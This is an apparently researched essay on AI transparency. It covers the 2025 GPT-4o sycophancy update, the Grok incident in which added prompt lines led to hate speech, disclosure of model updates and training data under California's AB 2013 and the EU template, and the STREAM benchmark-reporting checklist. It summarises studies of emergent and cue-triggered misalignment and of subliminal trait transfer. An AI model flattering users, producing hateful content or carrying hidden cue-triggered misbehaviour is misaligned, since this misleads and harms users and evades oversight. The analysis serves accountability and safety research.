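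### Which instructions changed in Grok

Outsiders had more to read in Grok's case than in GPT-4o's. In May 2025, somebody at xAI changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and the chatbot began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company then published its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can compare versions of a file.

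*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a published instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Another line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described users' complaints about the new instructions. Grok's offensive posts were at their worst later that day.

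Willison guessed that the published lines were to blame, but xAI gave a different explanation in a statement that *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code that ran before a post reached the chatbot, and the update accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July. The underlying language model had not changed.

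To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what difference it makes. The company identified three instructions as responsible:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

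xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values, and to match the tone of whatever came earlier in a thread, including hate speech.

Willison then searched the history of the published prompts for the first of these lines and found that it had never been there. When Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared, Grok had been running with the extra instructions for almost nine hours, and Grok's critics were studying a text that did not include them.

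Willison noted that xAI updated the public files by hand, and recommended that the company publish new prompts automatically when they go into use. This would prevent delays, but it might not have revealed the July problem, because an automatic copy of the prompt file would omit any instructions that other code adds afterwards. To include those, xAI would need to publish the full instructions that the model receives.

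Three lines of text also seem unlikely to explain all of Grok's behaviour. xAI published no figures from its ablations. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change to the system prompt can't make other companies' models produce Nazi content. Musk blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. The most plausible account is probably that the instructions triggered the behaviour and something in Grok's training made it possible, in which case publishing the prompt would have disclosed only part of the cause.

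### What readers can do with a published prompt

A published prompt history is useful mainly because outsiders can test old versions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using prompts that xAI had published at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May prompt, but said under the 6 July prompt that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

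FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that, overall, by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues such as abortion. A reader of the prompts could have guessed the shift to the right but not the shift to the left. Unlike the effect of a regression coefficient, the effect of a line in a prompt can't be seen until somebody runs the model.

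The reporters also tested a business version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the political slant. It is weaker evidence about what caused the posts praising Hitler, because the reporters asked survey questions, while the chatbot on X was replying to other people's threads.

Some behaviour doesn't come from any line in the prompt. xAI released Grok 4 the day after it switched off the chatbot on X, and users soon noticed that the new model sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the system prompt didn't tell it to. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own as an AI but was made by xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said.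 xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis, which Willison (2025) found on GitHub. Reading the earlier prompt would not have revealed the problem.

Other instructions leave much less to the model than "Keep it engaging" does, and a reader can predict their result fairly well. Willison quotes a 2026 prompt for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It contains a notice that the company suspended two of its models in June and restored them on 1 July, and an instruction to confirm this if anyone asks.

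Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) looked at eight developers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not its API, and Willison found that they leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. Under the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, companies should include the system prompt in a report on each model, along with the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse. Those other items are statements of intent, like the *Model Spec*, so the prompt is the only one a reader can run.

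Disclosing a system prompt is therefore useful but incomplete, because two models with the same prompt can behave very differently. If the disclosed text is complete and outsiders can use the model, they can test how much of its behaviour depends on the instructions.

### What an updating item would have to require

TRIPOD-LLM's item on updating covers the results of any update, including the updated model's performance. OpenAI could have satisfied it in April 2025 by reporting good scores in maths and coding. To catch either incident, an item would have to require developers to report what they changed, which behaviours they measured again, and the results before and after.

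| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change | A new reward signal from user feedback, plus changes to memory and data | Code that added old instructions to the prompt |
| Behaviours to measure again | Praise for bad work, dropping correct answers, support for harmful plans | Replies in threads that contain hate speech |
| Results before and after | Failures by the old and the new model on the same questions | Failures by the whole product with and without the new code |

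A full description of the change to Grok would have been useful even without results. Anyone could have read the added lines, and some people would have suspected the one about offending the politically correct. xAI found the lines it blamed within days, because deleting a sentence and trying again is quick. Testing a reward signal the same way requires training the model again without it, and OpenAI described no such experiment for GPT-4o. A sentence about thumbs-up data might have made an outsider suspicious, but nearly all the value of a report on GPT-4o would have been in the results, because OpenAI knew far more than that sentence would have disclosed and still didn't foresee the effect.

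The item would also need to define an update broadly enough to cover changes to the weights, the system prompt and any code that alters what the model receives. A rule that applied only to new models would have missed both updates, because xAI had not changed Grok's model, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4o's name and expected the change to be subtle.

A developer that waits until after an update to choose which behaviours to report can pick the ones that improved. The developer's own stated goals would be a sensible starting point for choosing them in advance. If OpenAI had been obliged to test every section of the *Model Spec* before each release, it would have had to test for sycophancy. A stated goal can therefore determine which results a company has to report, even if it discloses nothing about how the model behaves.

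The tests would need enough questions to distinguish a real change from chance, and they would need to cover more than one kind of flattery. A model could produce correct answers every time users dispute a fact and still praise their bad business plans.

Companies could run the tests automatically on every change to prompts or code and publish the results monthly, or whenever a figure moves by more than a set amount. This would answer the objection that they make changes too often to publish a report for each one. Publishing results afterwards would not have protected anybody during the 16 hours that Grok's update was live, but a requirement to publish would have forced both companies to run the tests, which could have stopped the releases.

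### How developers report updates in 2026

OpenAI's reporting on sycophancy got much better when it replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, lists less sycophancy among GPT-5's main improvements. In a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the company gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In an early trial, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement but warns that a company may only be teaching its models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. A test that counts obvious flattery could not distinguish that from a real reduction in sycophancy.

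Later that year, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August and 3 October versions on new sets of test questions, including one on emotional reliance. It identifies both versions and reports the behaviours tested and the results, which is close to what a reporting item on updates should require.

Smaller changes got less attention. OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after complaints that it was too formal. It announced that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. OpenAI at least named the behaviour and the version used for comparison, but it gave no figures.

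OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show that the company kept its promise about known limitations inconsistently. In June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode might slightly reduce sound quality and produce odd noises. It also withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week because automatic monitoring had detected more problematic content. But between January and May 2026, OpenAI announced five updates to its Instant models, the faster ones that many people use by default, and none of the five notes contains a behavioural measurement or a list of known limitations. They describe changes in style, such as making the model "more conversational" in January and "more measured and grounded in tone" in February.

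The January change was an edit to the system prompt, and the note doesn't include the text. The February update also reached developers through the API under the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026). Researchers who used that name before and after 10 February tested different models, even if they reported it exactly in their papers.

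In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two of its settings, and unintentionally shortened it at a third, called Extended. It corrected the mistake on 4 February, more than three weeks later. Until then, anyone who tested the model on Extended could have reported the model, date and setting correctly without knowing that the setting had changed.

The May update may have reduced flattery. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a message that described the new model as better on sycophancy, factuality and multilingual performance. The message gives no figures, and the official note doesn't mention any of these improvements.

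OpenAI has also begun to measure how well its models follow the *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a public set of 596 prompts that covers every section on text conversations. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, grades each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Instant 82%, GPT-5.3 Instant 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o, because OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* since training that model. Even so, readers can infer more about how a model will behave from these scores than from the goals alone.

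The scores are too coarse to catch another update as flattering as GPT-4o's in April 2025, though. The 596 prompts cover 225 points, an average of fewer than three each, and Guo and Wolfe describe the result as a "low-resolution view". Even if ten of the prompts concerned flattery, a model that failed all ten would lose only 1.7 percentage points overall. OpenAI says it has separate, more targeted tests for sycophancy. If it published those results for the old and new versions with every Instant update, readers could at least see whether the flattery had come back.

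## Training-data descriptions: two disclosure laws and two experiments

GPT-4o learned to flatter users partly from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI described the ratings' role only after the update had gone wrong. Two laws now require developers to publicly describe their training data, whether or not a problem occurs. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires a summary on an official template, and regulators have been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026.

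According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the stated aim of AB 2013 is to let consumers compare AI systems and decide how much confidence to have in them. It is therefore fair to ask whether anyone could learn how a model will behave from a description of its training data.

### What the two laws require

AB 2013 requires the developer of a generative AI system to post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website. The full text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, lists twelve items the summary must cover. The EU template has more detailed questions on many of the same subjects.

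| Subject | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Separate answers on public datasets, licensed data, other private data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data |
| Websites | No separate item | The sites that supplied the most data |
| Size | Number of data points, which may be a range | One of three bands for each type of content |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data and first used them | Newest data, and the period of crawling |
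| Copyright | Whether any data are protected, bought or licensed | Licences, and how the developer respects opt-outs |
| Personal data | Whether there are any | Which of the developer's services supplied user data |
| Cleaning | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | Measures to remove illegal content |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Which models generated them |
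| Parent model | No item | Any earlier model that this one modifies |

AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022. Developers must post the information again before each "substantial modification", which includes fine-tuning that materially changes what the system does or how well it works. A developer who expects an update to have only subtle effects, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, could easily decide that the update isn't a substantial modification. Crowell's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

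The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* in July 2025. On the document's web page, the Commission describes the aim as "a common minimal baseline". Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in about 270 words. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data, but doesn't name any datasets. OpenAI says the datasets contain trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and may include copyrighted works and personal information. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the summary touches on all twelve items, and expects other developers to model their disclosures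 on those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's disclosure is longer, but Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, found it "maximally vague". Anthropic says it trains its Claude models on "billions of tokens" of text, images and multimedia. Johnston considers that a huge underestimate, because Meta used 15 trillion tokens for a model in 2024. But 15 trillion is also 15,000 billion, so Anthropic's statement could be literally true of almost any large model. For the dates of data collection, Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card, but Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Johnston also suspects that Claude wrote the disclosure, though that matters less than whether it is accurate. Even so, Johnston thinks it may be the best disclosure among Anthropic's peers.

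The EU summaries are longer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and names one public dataset, Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages). Most of the summary's text also appears word for word in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), which describes a model released nine months earlier. The main differences fit in a small table.

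| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Newest data | August 2025 | 6 August 2026 |
| Period of crawling | About 2018 to August 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |
| Named sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |

The summaries give no indication of which of the two models flatters users more. OpenAI also states that each summary applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so the GPT-5.2 summary seems to cover that model both before and after OpenAI changed the model's style in February 2026.

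xAI became more specific between its first and second attempts. In July 2026, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) mentioned "social media posts" and synthetic data from "Grok". The company, by then renamed SpacexAI, revised the document in August to cover Grok 4.6. In SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the posts come from X and the synthetic data come partly from Grok 4.3. It also discloses that Grok 4.6 is a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, and that the extra training data included anonymised records of how people work in Cursor, a coding tool.

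The size bands give little information about how much data a model was trained on. Maynard compared eleven summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in the same top band for text as an open model with only three billion parameters. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. The questions about sources distinguished the models better. Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using all six kinds of source, while the Swiss AI Initiative reported only public datasets for its Apertus model and Bria reported only licensed data for its image model.

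### The lawsuit and EU enforcement

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law violates its constitutional rights, including freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles, Jesus Bernal, declined to block the law because xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports.

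xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 22 July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in the year. The trade-secret argument would be stronger if developers were revealing more. If 270 words for all of a company's systems are enough, compliance doesn't cost it many secrets.

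European enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research project that grades the EU summaries, reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance and that companies risk fines. By early December the researchers had found 80 summaries and graded 64. They also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which they found none.

The approach of enforcement probably encouraged providers to publish summaries. Before enforcement began, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral were publishing only brief descriptions, far less detailed than the template requires. All three have since published summaries. The GPT-5.2 summary is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before enforcement began.

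AIAL gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. A summary from the small developer Pleias got A+ for both. The summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got C and D+.

### Copyright and privacy

Many of these items mainly serve purposes other than predicting behaviour. A photographer may want to know whether a company copied her website, and a ChatGPT user whether OpenAI trains on his conversations. The EU summaries answer the ChatGPT user's question fairly well. OpenAI states that it may train on ChatGPT and Codex conversations, depending on users' settings, and says where to find the controls.

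The photographer gets less help. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the template requires developers to list the websites that supplied the most data. OpenAI instead described kinds of site, such as "community and general-interest sites, and region-specific portals", so she can't tell whether hers was included. OpenAI does explain how website owners can block its crawler. Maynard reports that 38 organisations of creators and rights holders have complained that the EU's rules don't give them enough information to exercise their rights.

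Better answers would serve these purposes even if they did not help predict behaviour. For example, a full list of websites could quickly answer the photographer's question.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on thousands of coding requests paired with answers whose code had security holes. The users had not asked for the holes, and the answers did not mention them. After this training, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

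How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how the models generally behaved.

Betley and colleagues' control experiment provides the most important result for a disclosure item. Its dataset had the same insecure answers, but users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the teaching requests explain the insecure code, so the model doesn't have to learn that the assistant means harm.

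Two developers describing these datasets under AB 2013 could both write "about 6,000 coding tasks, each with a solution in Python". If they also disclosed that many of the solutions have security holes, their descriptions would still match. The datasets differ only in the users' requests, which no item in AB 2013 or the EU template requires developers to describe.

The datasets are also too small to show up in a summary of everything a model was trained on. If each example has about 300 tokens, 6,000 examples contain 1.8 million tokens, which is less than one five-millionth of the 10 trillion tokens at which the EU's top band begins.

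### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Later work has weakened the contrast between the two datasets. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they added a note to the same questions saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o, trained in the same way, was 0.3%.

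The team found the same pattern when it mixed bad training examples with good ones.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near zero | Near zero |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | At most about 2% | 43.3% |
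| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

The cue for the mixtures with chat was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. For the recipes, the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip into one about a fishing trip.

One of their experiments bears on the Grok incident of July 2025. Some developers try to prevent emergent misalignment by training with a system prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues did this with the insecure code, using a prompt that told GPT-4.1 it was a malicious assistant. The trained model then gave misaligned answers at an especially high rate when given an instruction made up largely of lines that xAI had blamed for Grok's posts. The same instruction had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. The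 experiment doesn't reveal what was in xAI's training data, but it shows that whether an instruction is harmful can depend on how the model was trained.

### The same data with different results

Even someone with the whole dataset might predict the wrong behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on the insecure code, each with two random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. The effect appeared with both seeds in only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest. In three others it was statistically significant with one seed but not the other, although the data hadn't changed.

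The length of training also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of the 40 training steps, with no significant sign of misalignment, but it was clearly misaligned by the end. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

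That seems a little optimistic, given how much Dubiński and colleagues found by changing the questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein also tried hostile prompts, the version of Qwen3-235B they had stopped training early did about as badly as the fully trained one. The comparison models are imperfect too, since *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews studies in which supposedly harmless training data also caused some misalignment.

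With a regression, by contrast, readers can tell from a description of the data where to stop trusting the predictions. The data used to develop EuroSCORE II included no 99-year-olds, so a surgeon knows to be wary of its estimate for a patient of that age. A patient well inside the range can still get a bad estimate, as many did in Bogotá.

The insecure-code models had no such edge. They went wrong on everyday questions, such as how to make a quick buck, which must be very well covered in the pretraining text. The fine-tuning data were only about coding, but the worst changes appeared on other topics. Adding 6,000 unusual patients to a regression's training data could also change its predictions for everybody, but anyone could see the change in the coefficients.

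### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data in which even a careful reader would find nothing suspicious, unlike the insecure code. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on what was left. The student came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

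The filtering removed 23 to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning, and Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud and colleagues transmitted misalignment as well as harmless preferences. More generally, researchers have found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

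In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, subliminal learning worked mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same weights, which suggests that the numbers don't contain information about owls that any model could learn.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer the most detailed explanation so far. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, known as a steering vector, can push the model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated two such shifts:

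teacher's shift = average activations with "You love cats" − average activations with a neutral prompt

student's shift = average activations after fine-tuning − average activations before it, both with the neutral prompt

The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, its shift was almost unrelated to the teacher's.

The researchers then tested whether the shift was the cause. They kept the instruction to love the animal but removed the shift from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, and students trained on those numbers hardly picked up the preference. When they added the shift without any instruction, the preference passed to the student. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour.

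The rough explanation is that the shift making the model love cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student has the same weights, so acquiring the shift helps it learn to write the same numbers, and the love of cats comes with the shift. In a different model, the shift for loving cats affects numbers differently, so imitating the numbers doesn't produce that shift. Blank and colleagues checked this with two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. Steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

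They could also predict which preferences would transfer. For four of the 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the shift had no effect on one model's stated preference, and none of those four preferences passed to the student.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) mentions an earlier result that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect. A developer could therefore have two datasets with the same numbers in a different order, only one of which passes on the preference, which makes such data hard to describe. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) looked for the signal in finer statistics. During the pretraining of eleven small models, a preference for dogs became easier to transfer, and the first number in the teacher's answers became less varied, a statistic that a public summary is unlikely to include.

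Some doubt remains about how far the effect extends. Blank and colleagues got it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and trains only those. When they trained all the weights, the shift was weaker and less consistent, and the preference didn't transfer. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites one team that considers the whole effect an artefact of LoRA, and another that passed a trait between models with different architectures by using ordinary text instead of numbers. In the paper's own experiments, if the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly as each student taught the next.

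### Which items distinguish the datasets

Each experiment compares two datasets with different effects, so an item is empty here if both developers could truthfully give the same answer.

| Item | Insecure code or the same code for teaching | Numbers from a teacher told to love owls or from a neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, size and dates | Same answer | Same answer |
| Type of content | Same answer | Same answer |
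| Copyright and personal data | Same answer | Same answer |
| Cleaning and filtering | Same answer | Same answer |
| Whether the data are synthetic | Same answer | Same answer |
| Name of the model that generated the data | Same answer | Same answer |
| Users' requests in the examples | Different | Same answer |
| Instructions or training given to the generating model | Same answer | Different |

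Eleven of the twelve items in AB 2013 fall in the first five rows. The other covers how the data serve the system's purpose, and a developer could always satisfy it by writing "to improve the model's abilities". The medical checklists have the same weakness, since their items on data sources were also written for models whose coefficients a reader could see.

The name of the generating model is more useful than it appears in the table. Outsiders can use it to decide what to test for first, though it doesn't rule out any behaviour in the new model. If GPT-5.4 had an odd habit, researchers would have a good reason to look for the same habit in GPT-6 Astra. The EU template's question about parent models helps in the same way. Grok 4.6 is a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, so any fault found in the older model is worth testing for in the newer one.

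The two answers are more informative together. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tune of an earlier model. If Cloud and colleagues' result holds for models of this size, GPT-5.4 is therefore less likely to have passed on a hidden preference through data such as number sequences. This is weak reassurance, because ordinary text may be able to carry traits between different models. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models", which it doesn't name and outsiders can hardly test.

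AB 2013 requires much less. In its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), Inflection AI includes "synthetic distilled data" among its sources. Distilled data normally come from another model, which Cloud and colleagues would call the teacher. The law requires a developer to disclose whether it used synthetic data, but not which model produced them.

A better item on lineage would cover the generating model's exact version, its system prompt, any fine-tuning it had received for the job, and whether it shares starting weights with the new model. In the owl experiment, the system prompt would have revealed the trait. That wouldn't always happen, because a generating model can also acquire a trait through fine-tuning or have one that nobody has noticed.

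For fine-tuning data, developers could publish a random sample of complete examples, including both requests and answers. Fifty examples from each of Betley and colleagues' datasets would be enough to show which dataset was for teaching. But a random sample could easily miss a rare kind of example. If one example in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including a bad one.

Publishing all the data would avoid that problem and let other people train models on them. Those people would also need to know the training settings and when the developer stopped training, and few could afford the computing for a frontier model. Testing the finished model costs far less, and a good description of the data can help testers choose their questions. A tester who asked Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4.1 ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong, but one who knew that the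 training requests had mentioned teaching might have thought to mention a class in the questions.

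## Company reports on frontier models compared with the STREAM checklist

Developers usually test a finished model themselves and publish many of the results in a model report. Some tests of a frontier model (one of the most capable at its release) check for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer may cite the results as evidence that the model is safe to release. Outsiders can judge this argument only if they know how the developer ran the tests.

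*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.) A group of AI safety and biosecurity researchers published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. For each criterion, a model report gets half a point for the minimum information and a full point for nearly all the details. The information must be in the model report itself, not in another paper that it cites.

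Like TRIPOD, STREAM covers only reporting, not the quality of the tests. McCaslin and colleagues tried to stop companies from scoring well with vague answers. They preferred narrow questions, such as whether a report states if anyone independently reviewed the answer key, to broad ones, such as whether it describes how a test was developed.

### What STREAM adds to the older checklists

Much of STREAM would be familiar to a medical statistician.

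| STREAM category | Criteria | Closest older items |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Definition of the outcome, and thresholds such as the score that triggers a sepsis alert |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Sample size, and how assessors judged the outcome |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Prompts and settings in TRIPOD-LLM, but nothing in TRIPOD 2015 |
| Model performance | 3 | Performance measures with confidence intervals |
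| Baseline performance | 5 | Comparators, such as a control group or a rival risk score |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Limitations, and the registration of a trial's plans in advance |

The main additions concern elicitation, safeguards and the results that would have changed the company's mind.

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts that testers use to draw out what a model can do. A regression doesn't need elicitation, so EuroSCORE II gives the woman with the valve a risk of 1.2% whoever calculates it. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a language model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra software around it. When testers also give it more time and keep the best of five attempts, it scores 63.7%. If human experts averaged 62%, as they do in another of the invented examples, a company could truthfully report that the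 same model scored far below the experts or level with them.

STREAM requires companies to describe the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the limits on time or length. A detailed description narrows down how the test could have been run, but a company that writes only "we used custom fine-tuning" tells readers almost nothing.

Safeguards also affect the score. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and may add filters that block certain answers. If testers leave these in place, a low score may mean only that the model refused to answer, in which case a criminal who got around the safeguards would have a much more capable assistant. Companies must therefore report which safeguards were active and how hard the testers tried, if at all, to get past them. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. In two tests in one of OpenAI's model cards, the version with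 safeguards did better, possibly because the training that removed the refusals had also made the model worse.

STREAM also requires companies to state what evidence would have overturned their conclusion, and whether they committed to that standard before testing. In one example, a company tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on at least two benchmarks. Without such a commitment, a company could describe a model as "medium risk" whatever its scores.

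Readers learn more about the company than about the model from a few of the criteria. Under one of these, companies must report how long staff had to consider the results before release, because in the past some had only hours or days. The answer could be "two weeks" for a dangerous model or a harmless one, so it doesn't show what the model can do. Readers might still reasonably distrust a conclusion that staff reached in an afternoon.

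### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed available. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it.

Two analysts independently graded the reporting for most of the tests, but only one did the initial grading of the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They also sent their grades to the companies' safety teams for comment. All three authors had helped to write STREAM, so the assessment was not independent, but they published their reasons for each grade.

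Sixteen of 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one of the company reports, and eight of these were fully met. (The total is 23 rather than 28, probably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders.) The reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest counts for a single test were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

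Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores.

None of the company reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or specific results that would have overturned its conclusion. As in academic papers on prediction models, most of the missing items would help someone check the work. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain what combination of results would have changed its view of the risk.

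The lack of example questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 33 private questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether these require the model to recall facts or to plan. The test is also small, so a model that got about half the questions right would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 66%.

### How a change of format hid an improvement

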